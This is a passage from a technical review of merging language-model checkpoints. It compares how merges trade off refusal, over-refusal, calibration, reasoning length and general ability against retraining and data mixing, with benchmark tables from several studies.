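With these lengths, an equal merge is close to the base model plus half of the refusal vector, because adding half of the grading vector makes the total change only 2% to 3% longer. The scores therefore give a rough idea of what half of the refusal training does. The linear merge had 88% of the refusing parent's gain in attack resistance over the base model, but only 62% of its increase in over-refusal. The rest of the training raised attack resistance slightly and over-refusal by the same amount.

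Merging rules that favor large changes did worse. When the parents' changes to a weight had opposite signs, TIES kept the refusing parent's change 73.5% of the time. The TIES merge answered only slightly more benign prompts than the refusing parent and refused fewer attacks. The DARE+TIES merge was worse than the refusing parent on both measures.

The difference in length could reflect the amount of data, so Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The share of the parent's weights that changed by more than 0.002 fell about 40-fold.

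| Model, with matched data | Correct harm grades | Attacks refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing parent | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Linear and SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE+TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

Grading still collapsed under three of the four rules, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the collapse. DARE+TIES reversed its earlier result, producing the most correct grades and the fewest refusals. Choudhary and colleagues take this as evidence that vector length plays a role, but they caution that the retrained parent was also a weaker refuser. This merge's refusal rates are almost identical to the base model's (28.7% and 92.9%), which suggests that merging erased nearly all of the refusal training.

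Another possible explanation is that the two skills need different amounts of change. The base model already refused over a quarter of the attacks but almost never produced a correct grade. Strengthening an existing behavior may take only part of a task vector, while learning a new output format may take most of it. Merging the grading parent with the base alone would help distinguish the explanations, because if grading still collapsed, the refusing parent would not be the cause.

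To find the parts of the network that each skill depends on, Choudhary and colleagues also switched off as many of the model's 104 attention heads (components that move information between words) as they could without hurting performance. The grading parent needed 76 heads and the refusing parent 63, with 46 in common. After linear merging, 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusing parent needed were still necessary, compared with 13 of the 30 that only the grading parent needed. Every merge kept about half or more of the grading parent's necessary heads, yet none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. Checking which components survive a merge therefore can't replace testing the merged model's behavior.

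The experiment's main weakness is that every merge used α = 0.5. Equal coefficients are an arbitrary choice when the vectors differ so much in length, and giving the grading parent a larger share might have preserved more of its skill. Choudhary and colleagues recommend trying other coefficients and scaling the vectors to equal length. The results also come from a single pair of 1-billion-parameter models.

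### Adding safety to a specialist

When the parent models have different skills, a developer can use task arithmetic to add both task vectors at full strength, as *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) does. Its method, MergeAlign, combines a specialist model that has had no safety training with a general chat model that is already safe.

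The researchers tested it on medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B, with Meta's chat version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the safe parent. These are the medical results. The last two columns give the share of responses that an automatic classifier judged safe on two sets of safety prompts.

| Model | Medical tests | Safe on BeaverTails | Safe on red-team prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialist | 61.4 | 67.8% | 29.7% |
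| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| SLERP, by layer | 62.2 | 95.5% | 92.3% |
| Specialist with ORPO training | 59.8 | 81.5% | 45.8% |
| Specialist with DPO training | 59.5 | 68.5% | 39.6% |

The merged model was about as safe as the safe parent and about as good at medicine as the specialist. The financial version gave similar results, scoring 99.7% and 97.9% on safety and losing 0.4 points on financial tests. Coefficients below 1 made the merges worse.

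The SLERP merge used a different coefficient for each layer, taking the first and last layers from the safe parent and the middle layers mostly from the specialist. For this pair, at least, that worked better than giving the safe parent 70% of the weight in every layer. On the red-team prompts, 92.3% of the SLERP merge's responses were safe, compared with 88.5% for the 70% merge, and its medical score was slightly higher.

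ORPO and DPO, which train a model to prefer some answers to others, did far worse here than merging. But the comparison is uneven because the researchers trained the specialist on 7,000 examples with LoRA, while the merge used the results of Meta's full safety training. Training all the weights raised ORPO's BeaverTails score to 89.6%, and a better dataset raised it to 86.1%. The results show that merging can reuse someone else's safety training with little compute, but they don't show that it beats well-tuned preference training on equally good data.

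MergeAlign also failed on a Qwen2.5 mathematics model, which became both less safe and worse at mathematics. It did make a Qwen2.5 coding model safer, with little loss in coding performance.

The experiments did not measure over-refusal. In one example, the medical specialist model listed ways to make a walkway slippery when asked, while the merged model warned that people could fall. The researchers count this as an improvement, and it probably is, but a model that gave a warning whenever someone mentioned a walkway would look just as good on this example. The medical tests would reveal a model that refused everything, but few of their questions look dangerous enough to trigger ordinary over-refusal.

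*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) deals with a model that was safe until a developer fine-tuned it for a new task. The remedy is to merge the fine-tuned model with the version from before. Since one parent descends from the other, this has a simple interpretation. If θ_safe is the earlier model and τ is the change from fine-tuning, then

(1 − α)θ_safe + α(θ_safe + τ) = θ_safe + ατ

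The merge therefore applies only a fraction of the new training. It works if this reduction removes a larger share of the damage to safety than of the new skill. According to the abstract, merging reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new tasks, across several tasks and models. The abstract does not mention over-refusal.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only some of a fine-tuned model's layers with those of a safe model. On Llama-3.1 fine-tuned for school mathematics, it merged 29 LoRA layers. The merged model solved 78.5% of the problems, more than the fine-tuned model, and was less harmful than the original chat model. Methods that merged every layer lost more of the math skill gained in fine-tuning.

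Merging can also pass on an unsafe parent's faults. Choudhary and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hammoud and others, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", which found that including a misaligned model can make the merged model less safe. Ma and colleagues' TIES merge of two Mistral models gave more harmful answers than either parent. This is a particular concern for opposed merging, which requires one parent that answers too many harmful requests. But in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment the refusing parent dominated, so developers can't assume that either parent will dominate, and they need to measure both harmful answers and needless refusals for each new pair.

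### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained one assistant to be too cautious and another to be too permissive, merged them at several coefficients, and compared the results with a sweep of the training setting. Jeong and colleagues come close to the merging step. SLIM's Llama merge and the best of the 36 measured models combined the same instruction-following and safety models in different proportions. The one that refused more harmful prompts also refused more benign ones, as expected when moving along a trade-off. But neither parent model was trained to miss a refusal target.

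In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) came closest to running the whole experiment. They trained a general assistant from Llama 2 7B on about 275,000 examples, after removing the refusals they could identify. They trained a second model from the same base on 66,161 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. They wanted to add a missing skill, but the data pushed the two models in opposite directions on caution.

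They added the refusal model's task vector to the general assistant with five different coefficients. For comparison, they retrained the assistant from scratch with five different amounts of refusal data, and also continued training the finished assistant on five amounts. From each group of five, they picked the model with the best average improvement on harmful and harmless prompts. They report changes relative to the general assistant, which correspond to these scores:

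| Model | Safety score | Harmless prompts answered | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 50.3 | 99.2% | – |
| Best merge | 86.8 | 92.8% | 517 |
| Best retrained model | 94.2 | 59.6% | 12,311 |
| Best model with continued training | 100 | 14.8% | 1,551 |

The safety score averages three tests, and the harmless prompts come from XSTest. The merged model scored 7 points lower on safety than the retrained model, but its answer rate on harmless prompts was 33 points higher. This is the best evidence so far that merging can improve the trade-off between caution and helpfulness. The training steps do not include training the original assistant, which a developer might already have.

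Changing the coefficient still mostly traded safety against answering harmless prompts. Morrison and colleagues suggest setting it to the number of refusal examples divided by the number of general examples, which is 0.24 here. Compared with the best merge in the table, that merge scored 2.5 points higher on safety (89.3), but its answer rate on harmless prompts was 2.8 points lower (90.0%).

The merge rule mattered more. Unlike task arithmetic, linear interpolation has to reduce the general assistant's share of the merge to add refusal, and it lost general skills and refused more harmless prompts. This problem should be smaller when both parents are complete assistants, because a refusal-only parent has few other skills to contribute.

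The retraining sweep was also a weak baseline. It varied the amount of refusal data but apparently never added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which reduced over-refusal in Xue and colleagues' experiments. Judging by the step counts, even the smallest mixture probably contained about 13,000 refusals. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, a mixture of 2,200 examples brought both error rates below 3%, though with a different model and different tests. A fairer comparison would merge two lopsided runs from a sweep like that one and test the result against the runs in between.

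## Interpolating between a model before and after alignment training

Developers do not always need to train two oppositely biased models on purpose, because ordinary alignment training leaves them with such a pair in the models before and after training. Alignment training turns a pre-trained model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. The pre-trained model follows instructions badly, but the probabilities it gives to its answers are often about right. Alignment training makes the model good at following instructions but often leaves it overconfident. Merging the two models might correct both faults.

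Since the aligned model descends from the pre-trained one, merging them simply undoes part of the alignment training.

### Expected calibration error

In symbols, if n_m of a model's N predictions fall into confidence bin m, its expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

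If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. An inaccurate model can still have a low ECE. For example, one that guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence each time has an ECE near zero.

### From the pre-trained model to the aligned one

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged the pre-trained and aligned releases of several open models, raising the aligned model's share in steps of 0.1. They first tested seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Alignment training had changed accuracy by at most three points but had raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66.

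These are some of the results for Gemma-3-12B, merged with SLERP. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, MATH consists of competition problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count.

| Aligned model's share | MMLU-Pro | ECE on MMLU-Pro | BBH | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.024 | 54.3% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 57.8% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
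| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 61.1% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 61.7% | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.311 | 62.7% | 46.8% | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 62.9% | 52.9% | 67.1% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 63.3% | 55.8% | 77.1% |

Hu and colleagues report merges that beat both parents, but in this table merges do so only on MMLU-Pro accuracy. At a share of 0.4, the merge is 4.4 points more accurate than the aligned model and 1.9 points more accurate than the pre-trained one. On every other measure, the merges fall between the parents. The 0.4 merge beats the aligned model on both MMLU-Pro accuracy and ECE, but its ECE is about nine times the pre-trained model's, and its IFEval score is nearly half lower than the aligned model's.

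The measures also curve differently. At the midpoint, accuracy on MMLU-Pro and BBH is 3 points above the straight line between the parents' scores, and accuracy on MATH is 7 points above it. IFEval and ECE are almost exactly on the line. For this model, then, merging gave more accurate answers than a random mixture of the parents would, but it only traded instruction following against calibration.

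Hu and colleagues conclude that merging becomes more effective and predictable as models grow. In the Gemma family, the best merge beat the aligned model on MMLU-Pro by 0.8 points at 4 billion parameters and by more than 4 points at 12 and 27 billion, with the best shares at 0.4 or 0.5. Qwen2.5 fits this pattern less well, since its gain fell from 5.1 points at 3 billion parameters to 2.8 points at 7 billion, with the best shares at 0.9 and 0.7.

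The choice of merge rule made little difference. At a share of 0.4, Gemma-3-12B scored 44.3% with SLERP, 44.2% with linear averaging and 43.8% with DARE+TIES, and ECE stayed between 0.219 and 0.232. This is a weak test of the rules, though, because SLERP on full weights is nearly the same as linear averaging, and a pre-trained parent has no task vector, so TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve.

Some benefits went beyond multiple-choice tests. On SimBench, which measures how well a model predicts the spread of answers groups of people give, the best merge scored 20.4, against 7.7 for the pre-trained model and 18.2 for the aligned one. An overconfident model is at a disadvantage on SimBench because it puts most of its probability on one answer.

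### Mixing in a tenth of the pre-trained model

A developer who needs a working assistant will be most interested in merges close to the aligned model. Each cell in this table gives the aligned model's result, then the result of a SLERP merge with 10% of the pre-trained model.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | ECE on MMLU-Pro | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.8% → 28.5% | 0.642 → 0.527 | 38.1% → 37.2% | 70.4% → 60.8% |
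| Gemma-3-12B | 39.8% → 41.4% | 0.533 → 0.430 | 55.8% → 55.1% | 77.1% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 47.8% → 49.8% | 0.478 → 0.341 | 63.1% → 63.1% | 80.6% → 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 37.8% | 0.469 → 0.267 | 37.5% → 25.3% | 58.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% → 45.0% | 0.451 → 0.277 | 49.0% → 35.8% | 71.4% → 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7% → 37.7% | 0.191 → 0.064 | 19.9% → 15.3% | 73.0% → 39.2% |

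For the two larger Gemma models, this is a good tradeoff, since ECE falls by 19% and 29% while IFEval drops by 1 to 3 points. For Llama, the same mixture cuts ECE by two-thirds without hurting MMLU-Pro accuracy, but it also cuts the model's ability to follow instructions almost in half, which a developer who looked only at accuracy and ECE would miss. Llama's IFEval score is 27 points below the chord.

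Safety can fall just as steeply. On ToxiGen, the set of statements about social groups, merging in a 10% share of the pre-trained model lowered Gemma-3-12B's safety score from 86.4 to 58.2 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the pre-trained Qwen model's 60.3. Hu and colleagues warn that merging may weaken safety training and advise developers to test any merge thoroughly before deploying it. Most of their Qwen merges scored one to three points below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen, although they write that no merge is less safe than the pre-trained model.

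The merges also scored slightly higher than both parents on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The two Gemma parents scored 56.2 and 56.4, and their midpoint merge scored 58.8. Whatever improves accuracy on MMLU-Pro may also improve it on questions about weapons. Neither test measures how often the merged models refuse requests.

### When the parents are not opposed, and cheaper repairs

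Other studies give mixed support to Hu and colleagues' claim that the damage to confidence is universal. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports it, having compared the pre-trained and aligned versions of six models and found that alignment training raised accuracy by 3.7% and ECE by 13.1% on average. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight such pairs on sorting users' requests by purpose, and ECE rose in five pairs and fell in three. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.173 to 0.066, whereas Hu and colleagues saw it rise from 0.063 to 0.451 on MMLU-Pro. The pre-trained and aligned versions of a model can therefore have opposite biases on one task but not on another.

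Developers can also correct overconfidence without merging, by using temperature scaling. They divide the model's logits by a constant, which they choose using labeled examples so that confidence matches accuracy. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident but doesn't change its top-ranked answer. Hu and colleagues point out that temperature scaling therefore cannot raise accuracy, and that it needs labeled data for each task.

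If the only target is a lower ECE, however, temperature scaling may work better than merging. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models, each on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, then tried both methods. They measured confidence by asking each model whether its answer was right. In all six cases, temperature scaling of the unmerged model gave a lower ECE than merging did. For Qwen-3-8B, the ECE was 0.117 with temperature scaling and 0.190 with merging.

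Merging achieved little in that experiment. The merged models were more accurate than both parents in four of the six cases, but by at most 0.6 points. The Qwen-3-8B merge was worse than its trained parent on both accuracy (48.1% against 49.5%) and ECE (0.190 against 0.179). One likely reason for the weak results is that the extra training had barely changed most of the models' ECE, which left little for merging to correct. Yeom and colleagues did better with Qwen-3-8B by also training it to judge its own answers, reaching 49.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.131. The same training raised ECE in the two smallest models.

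### Averaging before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of merge to preserve abilities instead of confidence, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to write answers that score highly under a reward model, which has learned from people's preferences. The abilities a model loses during this training are called its alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues taught OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions and then used RLHF to make it more helpful and harmless. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

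They averaged the weights from before and after RLHF at various coefficients and compared the results with other ways to limit forgetting:

- stopping RLHF early, at four different points
- penalizing changes to the weights, with five strengths for each of two penalties
- training with LoRA
- distillation, which penalizes changes to the model's outputs, at three strengths
- a moving average of the weights during training

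Every method preserved some abilities but lost some reward, and averaging had a better Pareto front than nearly all the others. In a second form of RLHF, averaging also beat the usual penalty on drifting from the starting model. Mixing pre-training data into RLHF gave better reading comprehension than averaging, but worse common-sense reasoning and translation, even with four times as much pre-training data as RLHF data.

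Averaging gave better models than early stopping, although both methods apply less of the training. Early stopping returns to an earlier point on the training path, while averaging moves along the straight line between the path's two ends.

Lin and colleagues then gave different parts of the network different coefficients. When they averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers and kept the rest from the RLHF model, both the reward and the other abilities improved. Averaging the middle or final layers gave different trade-offs. Their layer-wise method divides the network into three parts, fixes the mean of the three coefficients, and selects the combination that gives the highest probability to about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model. This further improved the trade-off between reward and other abilities. Dividing the network into six or nine parts worked slightly less well, probably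 because the coefficients overfitted to the reward.

They also applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model. Its win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The comparison did not include the merge's other parent, the model before alignment training.

Lin and colleagues recommend an average coefficient of 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without lowering the reward. A developer would need to check which model's share this is before using it. Under their formula, it is the RLHF model's share, but a merge with only 20% of the RLHF model would be unlikely to keep the full reward. The advice makes more sense if 0.2 is the earlier model's share.

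### Setting the length of reasoning

Developers also interpolate between models that answer directly and models that reason at length. The Kimi k1.5 team averaged one of each with equal weight. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the coefficient, using the same Instruct and Thinking releases of Qwen3-4B as Yang and colleagues. They tested the merges on IFEval and on AIME 2025, sampling 64 answers to each AIME problem.

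| Weight on Thinking | AIME score | AIME tokens | IFEval score | IFEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6% | 15,097 | 83.5% | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 16,794 | 79.7% | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 12,448 | 70.2% | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 11,189 | 68.8% | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 12,681 | 85.9% | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 17,574 | 86.9% | 1,556 |
| 1 | 80.4% | 22,813 | 86.6% | 2,091 |

At a weight of 0.8, the merge matched the Thinking release on both tests while using about a quarter fewer tokens. A random mixture of the two releases with the same weight would have scored about 74% on AIME and used 21,300 tokens.

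However, answer length does not rise steadily with the coefficient. The merges at 0.4 and 0.6 use almost the same number of tokens on AIME, but their scores differ by 15 points. A developer who searched only for a target length could pick the worse one. On IFEval, the 0.4 merge uses more than three times as many tokens as either parent and scores lower than both. A quadratic fitted to the parents and the midpoint would predict about 2,800 tokens for that merge, less than half the actual number.

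An example from Wu and colleagues suggests a reason for the poor IFEval scores. When asked to reply with one of three phrases, the 0.4 merge reasoned at length, like the Thinking release, but ended its reasoning with the wrong marker. A scorer that looks for the correct marker would treat that reasoning as part of the answer. Wu and colleagues also use the correct marker to detect thinking, so the sudden switch to thinking they observe between 0.4 and 0.6 may partly be the merges starting to end their reasoning with the correct marker.

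The switch came at a higher coefficient in a larger model. At the midpoint, the 4-billion-parameter merge produced the marker in 60% of its AIME answers, while the 30-billion-parameter merge produced it in none. The larger model did best on AIME at a coefficient of 0.9, where it scored 86.0% with 17,703 tokens. Its Thinking parent scored 85.0% with 19,227 tokens. A coefficient found on a small model may therefore need adjusting for a larger one.

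Wu and colleagues conclude that plain interpolation beats TIES, DARE, SLERP and task arithmetic, but they report five coefficients for interpolation and only one or two settings for each of the others. SLERP scored 62.6% on AIME with 10,944 tokens, almost the same as interpolation at the midpoint. Interpolation's advantage probably comes from choosing a better coefficient rather than a better merging rule. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) sets a coefficient for each layer from an estimate of the loss's curvature. It reports better accuracy with much shorter answers than other merging methods on six mathematics tests.

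### Why accuracy rose above both parents and refusal barely did

The curvature formula implies that a midpoint merge beats both parents only if it rises above the chord by more than half the gap between their scores. When Choudhary and colleagues merged a refusing model with a grading model, the average of the two refusal measures rose only 0.15 points above the better parent's, even though the merge was further above its chord than Gemma-3-12B was on MMLU-Pro.

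| Merge and measure | Gap between parents | Rise needed at midpoint | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro accuracy | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Refusal merge, average of two measures | 30.5 | 15.25 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, IFEval | 57.7 | 28.8 | −0.7 |

A merge can therefore beat both parents most easily on a measure where they score about equally well. Parents with opposite biases score far apart on the measures that define those biases, so the gains on MMLU-Pro are weak evidence about whether merging such parents will keep refusal within two upper limits.

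The two bends probably also have different causes. Most of the refusal merge's rise could come from its higher threshold for refusing. A multiple-choice test has no such threshold because the model must always pick an answer, so higher accuracy means the merged model ranks the right answer first more often.

Lin and colleagues offer a simplified theory of this kind of gain. In it, each parent relies on n weak cues, any of which can fail, and the parents share n_o of them. If both parents do the same task, their average is as accurate as a single model with 2n²/(n + n_o) cues. For example, if each parent uses 20 cues and they share none, the merged model performs like a model with 40. If they share 10, it performs like one with about 27, and if they share all 20, merging gains nothing. If the parents do unrelated tasks, one parent's cues are useless for the other's task, so merging again gains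 nothing. This would explain why averaging the early layers worked so well, since different tasks can use the same basic features of language.

The theory fits both results. The pre-trained and aligned versions of Gemma answer the same MMLU-Pro questions and may rely on partly different cues, while the refusing and grading models had learned different tasks. But nobody has measured which cues these models use, and Hu and colleagues explain their gains differently. They suggest that alignment training moves a model into a narrow region of low loss, and that merging moves it back toward a broader one, where models tend to generalize better. They acknowledge that they have no formal theory of why merged models outperform both parents.

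Two checkpoints with opposite refusal biases would at least share a task, recognizing harmful requests. Under Lin and colleagues' theory, merging them would improve recognition only if they had learned different cues. Two training runs on the same examples with different loss weights may learn nearly all the same cues.

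## Merging compared with retraining and hyperparameter search

A merged model can beat both of its parents and still be no better than a third training run would have been. When someone reports that merging beat a hyperparameter search, they may mean any of three things:

- The merge reached a point that the search did not try.
- The merge reached a point that the search could not have reached with any setting.
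- The merge reached the same point as the search at lower cost.

When a merge beats five training runs, a sixth run might still have matched it. Morrison and colleagues' refusal experiment has this limitation because its retraining sweep was a weak baseline. Showing that a hyperparameter search could not match a merge requires a dense sweep, and even then the result holds only for one base model, dataset and training method. Comparing the compute used by the two approaches requires counting every run on both sides, including those that produced useless parent checkpoints.

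### Rewarded soups

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known comparison with retraining. It introduced the method of training one parent on each reward and merging the parents. If θ_i is the parent trained on reward R_i, the merged model is Σ λ_i θ_i, where the coefficients λ_i are non-negative and sum to one.

The method rests on two working hypotheses. The first is that, for every reward R_k and every choice of coefficients,

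R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i)

The first claim is that a merged model earns at least the weighted average of its parents' rewards. The second is that the set of all merges, {Σ λ_i θ_i}, is a Pareto coverage set, meaning that every point on the Pareto front has a merge that reaches it.

Only the second hypothesis bears on the choice between merging and searching, because a training run can also beat the chord, as in the threshold example. Even if that hypothesis holds exactly, merges can reach the front but not go past it, so their advantage is that they take less compute. Rame and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true front of a real model, so they define it as the best that fine-tuning can achieve within a given procedure. They estimated it by retraining models on weighted sums of the rewards, (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂, and keeping everything else the same.

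For three pairs of rewards, they compared full fronts by hypervolume, measured here as the area between each front and an ideal point. Lower is therefore better, unlike in Xie and colleagues' results.

| Task | Rewarded soup | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The soup's area was 8% larger than retraining's on news summaries, 1% smaller on Reddit summaries and the same on captions. Merging thus roughly matched retraining but needed two training runs in total, while retraining needed one for each point on the front.

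Results on other tasks were more varied. For an image generator scored by two models of aesthetic taste, merging produced a better front than retraining. For an object detector, an equal average of specialists in small, medium and large objects only matched the model they had started from, and retraining on all three rewards did no better.

The closest case to merging oppositely biased parents is a simulated humanoid learning to walk. Its reward was its speed minus a constant times a penalty on forceful movements. Rame and colleagues trained a risky walker with the constant at 0 and a cautious one with it at 1. Merges of the two scored above the straight line between the parents' results, but a single run with the constant at 0.5 did slightly better and took half as much compute as training both parents. A developer who already suspected that 0.5 was about right would have had no reason to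 merge.

The paper's own efficiency analysis favors merging more strongly because it averages the reward over all possible preferences between two goals. By that measure, retraining needs many more than two runs to match one pair of merged parents. But a developer with a single behavioral target needs only one good model. The analysis also uses retraining settings picked at random from a grid of eleven, whereas a sensible search would choose each setting based on the previous results.

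### Why merging has no general guarantee

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that the second hypothesis can fail. Their argument starts from the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, which maximizes a reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. If the reference model gives answer y the probability π_ref(y), the best model for reward R gives it a probability proportional to

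π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

For a weighted sum of rewards, Σ w_i R_i, the exponent is the weighted sum of the separate exponents. The best model for the combined reward therefore averages the parents' logits, with the reward weights w_i as coefficients. Merging only approximates this because it averages the parents' parameters instead.

A small example shows how merging can miss its target. Suppose a model with two weights, u and v, chooses among three answers with logits of 2u², 2v² and 0. The reference model has both weights at 0, so it picks each answer a third of the time. One reward gives 2 to the first answer, the other gives 2 to the second, and each gives 0 to the remaining answers. With β = 1, the best model for the first reward has u = 1 and v = 0, and the best for the second has u = 0 and v = 1.

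If both rewards count equally, the ideal logits are 1, 1 and 0, which the network can produce with u = v = 0.71. The midpoint merge has u = v = 0.5 and logits of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it picks the worthless answer 23% of the time, compared with 16% for the ideal model. No other interpolation coefficient reaches the ideal, because the first two logits are equal only at the midpoint. Task arithmetic could reach it by giving each parent a coefficient of 0.71, since its coefficients do not have to sum to one.

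The example needs three answers because with only two, the difference between their logits would determine the model's behavior, and by the continuity argument, for any value between the parents', some merge would hit it. With three answers, two such differences have to be right at once. A developer with ceilings on both over-refusal and harmful compliance has the same difficulty.

Shi and colleagues prove that, under Kullback–Leibler divergence and under most alternatives to it, no interpolation is optimal for some combinations of network, rewards and reward weights. They add that even when an optimal merge exists, its coefficients may be related to the reward weights in a complicated way, so using those weights directly as coefficients can give a poor result. Xie and colleagues' conversion formula addresses a simple version of that problem.

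The theorem does not show how often merging fails in practice or by how much. It allows the network to be any continuous function of its weights, including unrealistic ones. In one of the paper's illustrations, reversing the signs of two matrices in an attention layer leaves the model's behavior unchanged but ruins any merge with the original. Two fine-tuned versions of one base are unlikely to differ in that way. If the parents differ only in a final linear layer, averaging weights is the same as averaging logits, and the merge is optimal. Rame and colleagues prove that both of their hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic and curve along the same directions, an assumption they consider reasonable for parents that stay close together.

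Shi and colleagues compared merging with averaging the parents' logits at every token, using versions of Llama 2 7B trained to be helpful, harmless or humorous. When all three rewards counted equally, averaging logits gave an overall reward 12.8% higher than merging, though it requires running all three models. It also beat merging on every pair of rewards. On harmlessness and humor, retraining beat both methods. Like the Bone Soups results, this suggests that rewarded soups can match retraining on some rewards and fall well short on others.

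### Mixing safety data or merging a safety model

Developers more often control behavior through the training data than through explicit rewards. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared training one model on a mix of safety and general data with merging two models trained on each separately. They started from a version of the multilingual model Aya 23 8B that had no safety training. They fine-tuned separate copies in six languages on general data, on safety data, and on a mixture with one safety example for every five general ones, then merged the general model with the safety model. They did this once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with further training by DPO.

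The table shows how much each model reduced harmful answers compared with the starting model, and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers over the starting model's on general questions.

| Model | Harm reduction, fine-tuning | Win rate, fine-tuning | Harm reduction, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| Safety data only | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
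| Mixture | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE+TIES | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

SLERP beat the mixture on both measures under both kinds of training. It also had a higher win rate than either parent. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging works better than mixing.

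However, the researchers tuned merging more than mixing. They tried four merging rules and searched over five values for the parents' contributions, but used a single proportion for the mixing baseline. Under DPO, that proportion was a poor choice, because the model trained only on safety data beat the mixture on both measures. A search over proportions would have found a stronger baseline, though we can't tell whether it would have matched SLERP. The result shows only that merging reached scores that one mixture did not.

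The choice of coefficients probably also explains why SLERP and linear merging, which are nearly the same rule on full weights, differ so much here. Aakanksha and colleagues let the coefficients vary by layer for every rule except linear merging.

With ordinary fine-tuning, SLERP reduced harm more than the mixture did on average across the six languages, but less in four of them, including English (64.4% against 69.1%). Its lead on average came mostly from Hindi, where it reduced harm by 65.1% and the mixture by 47.3%.

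A second experiment in the same paper used parent models without opposite biases. The researchers trained one model for each of six languages, all with the same proportion of safety data, and merged them with TIES. Compared with a single model trained on the mixture in all six languages, the merged model reduced harmful answers by up to 6.6 points more and had a win rate up to 3.8 points higher. These gains are similar in size to SLERP's. Merging can therefore beat training on a mixture even when every parent is trained for the same balance, so the gain from merging a safety model with a general one may have little to do with their differences in caution.

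Neither experiment measured over-refusal.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

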